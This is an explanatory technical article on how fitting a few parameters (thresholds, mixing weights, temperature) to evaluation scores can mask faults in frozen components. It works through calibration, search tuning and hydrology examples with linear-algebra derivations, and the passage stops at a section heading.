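# Compensating errors when a few parameters of an AI system are fitted to evaluation scores

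## What it means to fit a few parameters to evaluation scores

Most AI products consist of several parts. A service that answers questions about health guidance may contain a search component that fetches passages and a language model that writes an answer from them, often followed by a filter that decides whether to send the answer. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the term compound AI system for any system in which multiple components interact to do a task. Developers judge the whole system by running it on a set of test cases and computing an evaluation metric, a rule for turning its behaviour on those cases into a number. A familiar metric is accuracy, which evaluators often compute as the plain average of the scores on the individual questions, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

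If the evaluation score isn't good enough, the developers can retrain or replace a component, which takes time and money. Very often they instead adjust a few settings until the score is where they want it. This is cheap and usually works, but the new settings may compensate for a fault in a component they didn't change, so the fault remains even though the score has improved.

### The numbers that developers adjust

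Some of these settings act on confidence. A temperature is a single number that makes a model's stated probabilities more or less extreme, and a decision threshold is the cut-off above which the system acts. Other settings act on the measurement. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic fact-checkers, compares moving the checker's threshold with correcting its reported error rate for its known mistakes.

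Search components have settings such as the length of the passages they cut documents into and the number of passages they hand to the language model. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) reports tests of different combinations of such settings on 500 questions. For one system, the researchers left out a trained module that runs after the search, because retraining it for every combination would have taken too long. They assumed that the settings that ranked best without the module would also rank best with it, and much tuning relies on similar assumptions.

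A mixing weight decides how much each of two components counts. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, combined two ways of finding the right passage in UK public health guidance. One compares numerical representations of meaning, which a model called an encoder produces; the other counts shared keywords. Each method ranks the passages, and the combined score of a passage $d$ is

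$$R(d;\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{60 + r_{\text{encoder}}(d)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)}$$

where $r$ is the passage's rank. The researchers tried ten values of $\alpha$, from 0.50 to 0.95, and kept the best for each encoder. The weak encoder EmbeddingGemma, working alone, put the right passage first for 27% of questions. In the best mixture the figure was 63%. But the two keyword methods reached 61% and 65% with no encoder at all, so the mixture did about as well as keyword search by itself. The best $\alpha$ for EmbeddingGemma was also 0.50, the lowest value on offer, as it was for the other very weak encoder in the comparison. Feldman and colleagues published the separate scores, so nobody need be misled. Someone who saw only the 63% could easily think the encoder was decent.

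Training the smallest adapters also counts as fitting a few parameters. An adapter is a set of trained numbers that developers add to a model while its own weights stay fixed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an adapter with only 13 parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

### Compensating errors and masking

Suppose a language model reports a confidence with each answer, and the system passes the answer on only if the confidence is at least 0.70. Every confidence the model reports is 0.10 too high, so answers whose confidence should be only 0.60 get through, and too many of the delivered answers are wrong. The developers try other thresholds and find that 0.80 gives the evaluation score they wanted.

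*Fitted parameters* are the few numbers that people adjust until the evaluation scores match their targets. In this example, the fitted parameter is the threshold. A *frozen component* is any part that the fit leaves unchanged, such as the model. The model's confidences are 0.10 too high, and the threshold is now 0.10 too high as well, so the two errors cancel in every decision. A *compensating error* is an error in one part that offsets an error in another, so that together they have little or no effect on a score. The result is *masking*, which means that the fault in the frozen component no longer shows in the score.

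The fault remains, though. A user who sees 0.85 beside an answer should see 0.75. If a later version of the model reports correct figures, the system will withhold good answers that score between 0.70 and 0.80 until somebody moves the threshold back. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned of this from experience at Google. They wrote that a model that takes in a miscalibrated signal has probably fitted itself to the miscalibration, so silently correcting the signal disrupts the model.

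### Search at Google

Google's search products are a large-scale example of this kind of tuning. The Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) is a court exhibit with notes on how Google builds the signals that rank web pages. Engineers craft almost all of these signals by hand, apart from a couple that rely on language models. They take an S-shaped curve and set its threshold, in most cases by regression on page content, user clicks and human raters' labels. According to the notes, Google builds signals this way so that it knows what to fix if something breaks.

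Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) give a more detailed account in *Parameter Tuning in Personal Search Systems*, which describes how they tuned private search in Gmail and Google Drive. They cared about three metrics: the average position of the clicked result, the click-through rate (the share of queries that led to a click) and the mean reciprocal rank. The mean reciprocal rank is the average score over all queries, where a query scores 1 if the user clicked the first result, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and 0 if there was no click.

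For privacy reasons, the team could not store people's queries or emails, but it could store subscores, the intermediate numbers that the system computes on the way to a final score, such as how often a search term occurs in a message. With the subscores and a record of the click, the team could replay a query under different parameters and see where the clicked result would have ranked. A toy example in the paper has four documents and three parameters, and the user has clicked the document in third place. New parameter values move that document to first place, which raises the query's score from 1/3 to 1. One of the new values is an exponent of 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so this part of the formula is now the same for every document and is in effect switched off. The higher score reflects the better ranking but doesn't show whether that part was broken or merely unhelpful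 for this query.

The real systems were harder, because the team knew only some of their inner workings. Chen and colleagues call this a grey box, as against a white box, where everything is visible, and a black box, where nothing is. Their solution was to look for the visible subscore $s_o$ that correlated best with the final score $s_f$, and to tune only the parameters behind that one subscore. They estimated the new final score of each document as

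$$s_f \cdot \frac{s_o'(p)}{s_o}$$

with $s_o'(p)$ the value that the subscore would have had under parameters $p$. They then chose the $p$ with the best average metric over a week of logged queries, about a million from Gmail and 250,000 from Drive, and tested the winners on live users. Drive improved on all three metrics. In Gmail, which earlier work had already tuned well, the click position improved while the click-through rate dipped slightly and the mean reciprocal rank stayed put.

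The set of parameters is kept small partly because each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations, so a sweep over all of them soon becomes unworkable. Live trials don't solve this, because users get worse results whenever a trial uses bad values. In Google's past live sweeps, only about 4% of trials had brought a significant improvement, and many had made results worse. Chen and colleagues also tried Vizier, which Moitra and Sculley (2017), in *Google Vizier*, describe as Google's de facto engine for tuning parameters. It treats the system as a black box and proposes values to test. Three of its four live trials cut the click-through rate, and the team stopped early. There was also little to gain from more parameters, since doubling the set with randomly chosen ones barely changed the offline score, though Gmail gained somewhat more than Drive. The size of the original set is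 a trade secret.

Everything else in the two products stayed fixed, including parts that the team could not inspect. Every logged query had ended in a click on one of at most six emails or five documents. If the search never fetched an email, that email would not be in the logs, and reordering the logged emails could not reveal that it was missing. The offline score could therefore rise while that kind of fault remained. Chen and colleagues report no such fault, and some of its effects would have shown up in the live click-through rate.

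### Tuning a system and fitting a description

The formula that estimates the new final score is a small model of Gmail, separate from Gmail itself, and it can be wrong. When the chosen subscore correlated only loosely with the final score (the team put the threshold at about 0.75), the team found parameters that improved the offline metric but did not improve live search.

People easily confuse *tuning a system* with *fitting a description*. Tuning a system means changing the AI system's settings to improve its scores. Fitting a description means choosing the parameters of a model of the system so that the model matches the scores. A description's parameters include a judge's assumed error rates and the difficulty estimates that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) obtain for individual test questions by fitting a statistical model to benchmark results.

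The statistician Tony O'Hagan makes a similar distinction for computer simulations of physical processes in his slides *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016). He separates tuning parameters, whose "true" values nobody much cares about, from physical parameters, whose true values are often what the modeller wants to learn. A judge's error rate is like a physical parameter because a stated value for it can be true or false, while a mixing weight of 0.50 is just a setting.

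Masking therefore causes different problems in the two cases. When developers tune a system, the compensation happens inside the product, and users may well benefit. The risks come from whatever the metric leaves out and from later changes to the parts. When developers fit a description of the system, the product does not change, but people come to believe something false about it, because the fitted parameter takes a false value to compensate for an error in the form of the model and they treat that value as a fact.

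O'Hagan illustrates this with a one-parameter model of a machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The model is $y = \beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, which the model omits, so in reality $y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. The omission is a *structural error*, also called model discrepancy, which is a fault in the form or the frozen parts of a model that no value of the fitted parameters can repair. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan's estimate of $\beta$ is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 and the standard deviation is 0.012. With infinitely many, the estimate is 0.565 with no uncertainty, so more data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the machine at length, call such estimates "biased and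 over-confident".

### Why masking is different from overfitting

Masking is easily mistaken for overfitting, but the difference matters because the usual remedy for overfitting does little against masking.

The textbook chapter *Generalization* defines overfitting as fitting closer to the training data than to the underlying distribution, the whole population of cases from which the data came. An overfitted system has picked up accidents of its sample that do not recur, so its performance drops on new cases of the same kind. Developers can detect the drop with held-out cases, which are test items kept out of the fit but scored on the same metric. Settings can be overfitted as well as model weights. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of past tuning runs and found that in roughly 10% of cases, the settings that looked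 best in validation did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried.

Having few parameters is a real protection here. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, split the error of a fitted predictor into two terms:

$$L = \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}}$$

The approximation error $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the error of the best option available. The estimation error $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the additional error from choosing an option using a finite sample, and it includes the error due to overfitting. It shrinks as the sample grows, and for a finite set of options it rises only with the logarithm of their number.

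In the health guidance case, Feldman and colleagues chose among ten values of $\alpha$ using 7,929 questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, if $k$ options are tested on $m$ independent questions, the chance that any option's measured success rate is more than $\varepsilon$ away from its true rate is at most $2k e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For $k = 10$ and $m = 7{,}929$, all ten measured rates lie within about two percentage points of their true rates with 95% probability. Some questions share a source passage, so the real margin is probably a bit wider. EmbeddingGemma's climb from 27% to 63% is still too large to be sampling error, and it would also appear on new questions of the same kind.

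Fresh questions would also leave the encoder's weakness hidden, because keyword search would compensate for it as it did on the old ones. The same is true of the invented threshold example, since the confidences are also 0.10 too high on new questions and a cut-off of 0.80 works equally well there. O'Hagan's fitted line almost matches the real machine at an effort of 3, and it will match new measurements at that effort just as closely. At an effort of 20, far outside the data, the line predicts 11.3 units of work, but the machine delivers 6.5.

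Fitting only a few parameters does not prevent compensating errors. A single parameter can offset a fault if adjusting it can push the score in the opposite direction. A larger sample does not help either, because the approximation error does not depend on sample size, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out. If anything, fitting only a few parameters makes the problem worse, because the rest of the system is frozen, and the fit can only compensate for a fault in a frozen part, not correct it.

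*Structured Differential Learning for Automatic Threshold Setting* (2018) describes a procedure for setting the thresholds of a video analysis system, first by hand and then by algorithm. Developers set all the thresholds and make small corrections for the errors they notice. The algorithm then changes a threshold only if the new value would fix some minimum number of errors, such as ten. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting thresholds to chance errors, but it doesn't protect against the effects of the earlier manual corrections, which, according to the paper, "may mask other parameters which are the real cause of the remaining problems".

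## How a fitted parameter makes up for an error elsewhere

In the threshold example, fitting completely hid the fault's effect on the score. Most systems have several scores, and a fault changes some of them more than others. We can use a little linear algebra to calculate how much of the fault a fit can hide and how the hidden part affects quantities that nobody measured.

### The equations

Start from settings at which every score would match its target if the frozen components had no faults. Now let the frozen components contain a small error and let the fit adjust the parameters. To a good approximation, the scores miss their targets by

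$$r = A\,\Delta a + B\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is the list of residuals, one per metric, where a residual is the score minus its target. $\Delta a$ is the change in the fitted parameters, and $\delta$ is the frozen components' error, which the developers don't know. $A$ is a table of sensitivities whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which score $i$ rises when fitted parameter $j$ rises by one unit. $B$ is the same kind of table for the frozen components.

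If nobody touches the parameters, the residual is simply $B\delta$. A least-squares fit picks the $\Delta a$ that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, which is

$$\Delta a = -A^{+}B\,\delta$$

The symbol $A^{+}$ stands for the pseudo-inverse of $A$, equal to $(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$ when no fitted parameter duplicates another. Multiplying a pattern of score changes by $A^{+}$ gives the parameter change that best reproduces the pattern. The minus sign then reverses it. In other words, the fit finds the parameter change that most resembles the fault, as far as the scores go, and applies its opposite. The residual that people can still see is

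$$r = (I - AA^{+})B\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $AA^{+}$ picks out the part of a pattern that the fitted parameters can reproduce.

Now take a quantity that was not among the metrics. Let $C$ be its sensitivity to the fitted parameters and $D$ its sensitivity to the frozen components. After the fit, it is wrong by

$$C\,\Delta a + D\,\delta = (D - CA^{+}B)\,\delta$$

The $D$ term is the direct effect of the fault, and the other term comes from the fitted parameters shifting to compensate. *The predictive consequences of parameterization* (2013), an abstract on groundwater models, describes the same split, with adjustable parameters "forced to compensate" for fixed ones. Jørgensen (2020) derived the formula for economic models in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*. To test a fixed value, economists usually change it and recompute the result without refitting the other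 parameters. This gives only the $D$ term, and Jørgensen warns that it can mislead.

Masking is total if the fitted parameters can reproduce the fault's whole effect on the scores, because the visible residual is then zero. If they can reproduce only some of it, masking is partial. It is absent if they can reproduce none of it: $A^{+}B\delta$ is zero, the parameters stay put and the scores show the fault in full. (If $B\delta$ is itself zero, the scores don't show the fault either, but the fit has nothing to do with that. The metrics just don't reach the faulty part.)

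*Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) has one example in which fitting the parameters hides part of an error and another in which it hides none. The first is O'Hagan's machine, where the model leaves out friction. With his friction value of 0.05 and efforts spread evenly from 0 to 4, a lower slope absorbs about 95% of the lost work, measured by its square. The second is an exponential curve with a bump over the last third of its range, shaped so that no small change in the curve's two parameters reproduces any of it. The fitted parameters therefore keep their true values, and the bump stays in the residuals.

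### Two metrics and one parameter

Suppose a model answers questions on law and medicine and reports a confidence with each answer. The two metrics are its overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) in each subject, and both have a target of zero. The developers fit one parameter, a constant added to every confidence, so $A = (1, 1)$. The fault in the frozen model inflates confidence by $\delta = 0.2$ on law questions and by half as much on medical ones, so $B = (1, 0.5)$.

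Before the fit, the residuals are 0.20 for law and 0.10 for medicine. With $A = (1,1)$, the pseudo-inverse takes their average, so the constant moves by $-0.15$. This leaves $+0.05$ for law and $-0.05$ for medicine. With 100 questions per subject and an accuracy of about 70%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of nearly 0.05, so a developer could reasonably take both residuals for noise and miss the error completely, even though the fit masks only part of it.

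The effect on other subjects depends on $D$, while $C$ is 1 throughout because the constant applies to every answer:

| Subject outside the evaluation | $D$ | Error before the fit | Error after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, as inflated as law | 1 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Chemistry, unaffected by the fault | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Physics, where the fault lowers confidence | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

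The fit helps in history, but it creates an error in chemistry and makes the error in physics two and a half times as large. White, Doherty and Hughes (2014) similarly warned in *Quantifying the predictive consequences of model error with linear subspace analysis* that calibrating simplified models of natural systems may amplify the bias in their predictions.

*A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026), a paper on tuning climate and related models, recommends dropping the targets that the model cannot match with any parameter value, since keeping them forces the parameters to compensate. In the example, if the developers drop law and fit medicine alone, the constant moves by only $-0.10$. Law then has an error of $+0.10$, and chemistry's error is $-0.10$ instead of $-0.15$. But if they drop medicine, the constant moves by $-0.20$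 and chemistry's error grows. The developers can't tell which target to drop from the residuals of $+0.05$ and $-0.05$ that remain when they fit both.

### Counting metrics and parameters

Suppose the same developers track only the average overconfidence across the two subjects. They now have one metric and one parameter, with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.75$. The constant moves by $-0.15$ as before, but the residual is zero.

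Or suppose they keep both metrics and add a second parameter, a further constant for medical answers only. Both residuals are zero when the general constant is $-0.20$ and the medical one is $+0.10$. Chemistry answers, which were right before the fitting, are now 0.20 too low. That error is larger than it was with one parameter, even though the fit looks better.

When there are as many free parameters as independent metrics, $A$ is a square matrix with an ordinary inverse, so $AA^{+} = I$ and the residual is zero whatever $B$ and $\delta$ are. A small error in any frozen component therefore has no effect on the scores after fitting. *On Local Overidentification and Efficiency Gains in Modern Causal Inference* (2025) restates a matching statistical result by Chen and Santos. If a model is "locally just-identified", meaning roughly that it is flexible enough to match any small change in the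 data, no test can detect a small fault in it more often than the test raises false alarms, which is one time in twenty at the usual 5% level.

Only independent metrics should be counted separately. Accuracy and error rate count as one metric because they always change together. Adding questions to the same average, even a thousand of them, does not add a metric.

When there are more metrics than parameters, fitting cannot mask every possible fault, but it can still mask a particular one. If the model inflated confidence equally in every subject, one fitted constant would mask the error whether there were two metrics or twenty. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) discusses a similar case in research on the inner workings of language models. A formula that predicts the effects of altering a model's internal parts may rank those effects correctly but underestimate each by about 30%, which a single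 multiplier can correct. But if an effect appears only when two parts change together, a formula that adds up separate effects cannot predict it, however much data is used to fit the multiplier.

*Same World, Different Knowledge* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated drone whose controller has no wind sensor. One version of the controller attributes to wind any difference between the drone's observed acceleration and the acceleration it calculates for still air. Wind and acceleration each have three components, so before any smoothing there is always some wind that explains the motion exactly, even if the controller has the wrong mass and thrust for the drone. In strong wind, with correct figures, the drone reached its goal in 66 of 100 obstacle scenes. When the researchers gave only the wind estimator a mass 10% too high and a thrust 10% too low, the drone succeeded in 44. When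 they gave the rest of the controller the same wrong figures, it succeeded in 63, because the error in the estimated wind cancelled the error from mass and thrust when the controller combined them to predict the drone's motion.

Counting shows whether an error can go undetected, but how much harm the error does elsewhere depends on which parameters are frozen. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (Alegre Canton, 2026) shows this with an economic model of interest rates. The quantity of interest, estimated at 0.675, was the extent to which central bank announcements change people's beliefs about the economy. Alegre Canton compared 60 ways of dividing the model's parameters into fitted and frozen ones, and calculated the worst effect of errors in the frozen values amounting to 5% of their plausible ranges. The best division fits six parameters, and its estimate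 stays between 0.67 and 0.68. Another division also fits six, but freezes the strength of consumers' habits instead of the discount factor (the weight people give to the future), and its estimate ranges from 0.63 to 0.73. The worst division fits only the quantity of interest, and its estimate ranges from 0.12 to 1.23.

### When the cases change

The unmeasured quantity can also be the same score on a different kind of case. Suppose a scoring model predicts how useful people will find an answer. Usefulness $y$ really depends on accuracy $x_1$ and clarity $x_2$, both measured relative to the average answer:

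$$y = 2x_1 + x_2$$

The scoring model leaves out clarity, which is the same as fixing the weight of $x_2$ at 0 when it should be 1. Its only fitted parameter is the weight of $x_1$.

In the evaluation, more accurate answers also happen to be clearer, with $x_2 = 0.8x_1$. Usefulness is then $2x_1 + 0.8x_1 = 2.8x_1$, and the fit gives a slope of 2.8. It matches every case exactly, including held-out cases of the same kind. Later, people ask the system about harder subjects, where the most accurate answers are the most difficult to read, and $x_2 = -0.8x_1$. The true slope is now 1.2. For an answer with $x_1 = 1$, the fit still predicts a usefulness of 2.8, but people rate it at 1.2.

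The general formula gives the same figures. The frozen weight is too low by 1, so $\delta = -1$, and $A^{+}B$ is 0.8. For an evaluation case with $x_1 = 1$, $C$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.8, so the error is zero. For the later case, $D$ is $-0.8$, and the error is $(-0.8 - 0.8)\times(-1) = 1.6$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, which Jørgensen derives as a special case of the formula. If accuracy and clarity were uncorrelated in the evaluation, the fitted slope would equal its true value of 2, and the effect of clarity would appear as scatter in the residuals.

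*When precision exceeds fidelity* (Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which astronomers were measuring a black hole's mass. They infer the mass from the motion of nearby gas, which responds to the combined pull of the black hole and the stars. All the team's models used the same oversimplified curve for the gas's brightness. Three of them also had to infer the distribution of stars from the gas. When these three were fitted to blurrier observations, the inferred distribution could shift to compensate for the brightness error. This improved the fit but, by the team's estimate, made the inferred black hole mass between 22% and 66% too high, even with at least 100,000 data points. The team found no bias distinguishable from noise in sharper observations, or in models that took the stars' distribution from images.

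A fitted model can predict well far outside its data even when its parameters are wrong. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked AI agents to measure a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator, which in many tasks lacked some real physics. In one task, the simulator omitted a glued joint in the sample. The best fit looked nearly perfect, yet its conductivity was 12% too low. The agents also had to predict a measurement at three times the power and duration they could test. In the tasks with missing physics, Claude Opus 5.5's prediction was within its stated range every time, but its 95% ranges for the properties themselves held the true value only 62% of the time. The fault and the compensation nearly cancelled in the predicted temperatures, even well beyond the fitted data, but not in the conductivity. GPT-6 Astra reached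 94% on the properties and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99%, in part because they made $B$ small, in the notation above, by choosing experiments in which the missing physics hardly matters, such as gentle heating.

### Cancellation inside the metric

Errors can also cancel without a fitted parameter when the metric combines them across cases. In the law and medicine example, the leftover errors of $+0.05$ and $-0.05$ average to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would think calibration was perfect.

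The usual calibration check groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, so overconfidence on one kind of question can offset underconfidence on another. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such offsetting errors in 12 open language models on four benchmarks. They trained a separate model to find kinds of question on which confidence was consistently too high or consistently too low, and tested it on new questions. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the worse of the two regions it identified had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall figure. That region covered 41% of the test cases on average. The models were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants, so the figures may differ for products.

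Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Quantization changed many individual answers, but accuracy barely moved because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. These numbers were similar even though most answers were right to begin with, because a model's right answers tend to score further above the alternatives and so change less often.

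The most thorough demonstration comes from hydrology. Hydrologists often score a simulation of a river or spring with the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(\alpha - 1)^2 + (\beta - 1)^2 + (\rho - 1)^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average simulated flow divided by the average observed flow, $\alpha$ is the same ratio for the standard deviation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and observed flow. A perfect simulation scores 1. In *When best is the enemy of good*, Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023) tested this criterion, six variants of it and two older criteria that add up squared or absolute errors.

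The test record repeated one flood curve to make two floods, and each "simulation" multiplied each flood by a factor. There were 361 factors per flood, from about 0.44 to 2.29, which gave 130,321 combinations. Two of these simulations both make the first flood 25% too low, but one gets the second flood exactly right and the other makes it 20% too high. The other simulation is worse because it has the same error in the first flood and an additional error in the second. Yet it scored higher on the KGE and all six variants, and only the two older criteria ranked the pair correctly.

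Cinkus and colleagues then compared two simulations of the Unica springs in Slovenia over a year. One came from a neural network and the other from a bucket model, which represents the ground as a few connected stores of water. The table gives the components for both comparisons and the KGE values calculated from the rounded components.

| Simulation | $\beta$ (average) | $\alpha$ (spread) | $\rho$ (correlation) | KGE |
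|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flood 25% low, second exact | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| First flood 25% low, second 20% high | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Unica springs, neural network | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Unica springs, bucket model | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The bucket model got the average flow exactly right because it overestimated some floods and underestimated others. Its absolute errors added up to 1,611 cubic metres, against 1,394 for the neural network, but the bucket model scored higher on the KGE and five of the six variants. This comparison is weaker evidence than the artificial floods because the researchers chose the bucket simulation for its marked cancellation and relied partly on expert judgement to call the neural network better. The network's flows also varied too little, which may be a real defect.

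We can treat the artificial floods as a tuning problem in which the first flood stands for a frozen component and the second for a fitted parameter. Whenever the first flood was too low, the best score came from multiplying the second by a factor above 1, and whenever the first was too high, the best factor was below 1. This held for the KGE and every variant. If the first flood was wrong, a developer who started with the second exactly right and tuned it for the best score would therefore make it wrong too.

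Cinkus and colleagues recommend using criteria less prone to cancellation or giving the correlation more weight. At Unica, the neural network overtook the bucket model on the KGE once the correlation had four times the weight of each other component. However, the older criterion based on squared errors gives its best scores to simulations that vary too little. Absolute or squared errors prevent cancellation only between cases, so they don't help with the scoring model that ignores clarity, which has zero error on every evaluation case.

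### Where the linear argument stops working

The sensitivities in $A$ and $B$ are slopes at one setting, and a large error can move the system to a setting where the slopes differ. Jørgensen compared the formula with full refits of a model of household saving and found it fairly accurate even for larger changes. Alegre Canton cautions that the formula provides little information if the starting point is far from the truth. For the black hole, the largest correction came from the one fit in which a check on the linear approximation gave 3.3, when a value near 1 is normal. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues say this correction may be unreliable.

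Reversing the signs of the drone's faults left the cancellation incomplete. If the equations were exactly linear, every effect would have reversed too, and the cancellation would have stayed intact. Min and colleagues also tested a wind estimator based on a small neural network. With the mass too high and the thrust too low, the success rate fell from 67% to 49% when only the estimator had the wrong figures, and returned to 67% when the whole controller shared them. With the signs reversed, success in a single training run fell from 68% to 56% and recovered only to 60% when the whole controller shared the wrong figures.

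Some scores and settings also behave in ways that slopes don't describe. Accuracy on a finite test set changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and developers have to estimate $A$ from larger steps. Parameters also have limits, and a fit that reaches one, as the mixing weight did in the health guidance search, may compensate for less of a fault than the formula predicts.

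The formula for unmeasured errors also needs values for $B$, $C$ and $D$, so somebody must already suspect a particular fault. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues could calculate the effect of the brightness curve because they had a more flexible curve to replace it with. They did not do the same for other assumptions that their models share, such as gas moving in circles in a thin disc. Comparing the number of metrics with the number of parameters can be done without suspecting a particular fault, but it too covers only small errors, because a large error may require parameter values that don't exist. Rank tests use the same slopes and have the same limit, whereas profile likelihood refits the model at a series of values further from the original fit.

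## Correcting confidence with a single number

In the law and medicine example, the developers added a constant to every confidence. In practice, they would more likely use temperature scaling, which also has one fitted parameter but never pushes a confidence below 0 or above 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular after finding that the image classifiers of the time were much more confident than accurate. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes it as still the most popular way to calibrate a classifier.

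### How temperature scaling works

Before a model reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three answers have logits of 4, 2 and 1. At $T = 1$, which leaves the model as it was, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence in the top answer, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The ranking of the answers never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the largest logit largest. The model therefore gives the same answers as before, with the same accuracy. (Chatbots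 use the same formula to make their text more or less varied, but there people usually set $T$ by hand.)

Developers choose $T$ using a validation set of labelled questions that the model did not see in training. They pick the $T$ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct answer. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss has a single lowest point if the model gets at least one validation question wrong. If the model gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so a validation set too small to include a mistake can make the model more overconfident.

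Mattei and Loureiro also show that, at the lowest point, the average loss on the validation set equals the average loss expected if the model's probabilities were true. This single condition applies to an average over all the questions, so it can hold even if the model's confidence is too high on some kinds of question and too low on others.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of success is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, developers sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

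$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for one image classifier with 100 categories. Fitting a single temperature reduced the ECE to 1.26%.

The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, as Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) point out in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*. They found that many newer image models were underconfident to begin with. The formula also misses opposite errors in the same bin because they offset each other, as described in the previous section.

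### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard, and reports 90% confidence every time. It is right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones, so its average accuracy is 80%.

With two possible answers, a confidence of 90% means that the logits differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$. For 80%, the difference is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. When every answer has the same confidence, the cross-entropy loss is lowest where that confidence equals the average accuracy, so the fit chooses

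$$T = \frac{2.197}{1.386} \approx 1.585$$

All the answers fall in one bin, with a confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80%, and the ECE is zero.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, $T = 1$ | Confidence minus accuracy, $T = 1.585$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | −5 points | −15 points |
| Hard | 65% | +25 points | +15 points |
| All | 80% | +10 points | 0 |

The error on easy questions has tripled, from 5 to 15 points, and the model is still 15 points overconfident on hard ones. The average size of the error across the two groups is still 15 points, as it was before the fit. The correction has some value because it shrinks the largest error and lowers the average squared error from 325 to 225. But someone who saw only the ECE would conclude that nothing was left to fix.

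Held-out cases with the same proportions of easy and hard questions would also give an ECE of zero. But if hard questions made up 90% of the total, accuracy would fall to 68%, and a confidence of 80% would be 12 percentage points too high.

If the developers fitted each group separately, they would get a temperature of about 0.75 for the easy questions and 3.55 for the hard ones. No single temperature can make both corrections, because confidence starts at 90% in both groups and has to rise on the easy questions but fall on the hard ones.

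### The same problem with a threshold

Suppose a filter scores messages and flags those above a threshold. Manual checks have shown that 10% of messages break the rules, so the developers adjust the threshold until the filter flags 10%. English messages make up 80% of the traffic and Spanish messages 20%, and the true rate is 10% in both languages. The scoring model rates English messages too low and Spanish ones too high, however, and the filter flags 5% of the English messages and 30% of the Spanish ones. The overall rate is still correct:

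$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$$

Out of 1,000 messages, 80 English ones break the rules, but the filter flags only 40 English messages, so at least 40 offending messages get through. Only 20 Spanish messages break the rules and the filter flags 60, so at least 40 of those flags are wrong. The filter therefore misses at least 40% of the offending messages, and at least 40% of its flags are false, although the flag rate exactly matches its target. (A judge model's wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel in a pass rate in the same way.)

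If traffic later splits evenly between the two languages, the filter flags 17.5% of messages. The true rate is still 10%, but the developers could easily think that users had started to behave worse. If they raise the threshold until the filter flags 10% of messages, they hide the fault again.

### Earlier work on correct answers, single inputs and domains

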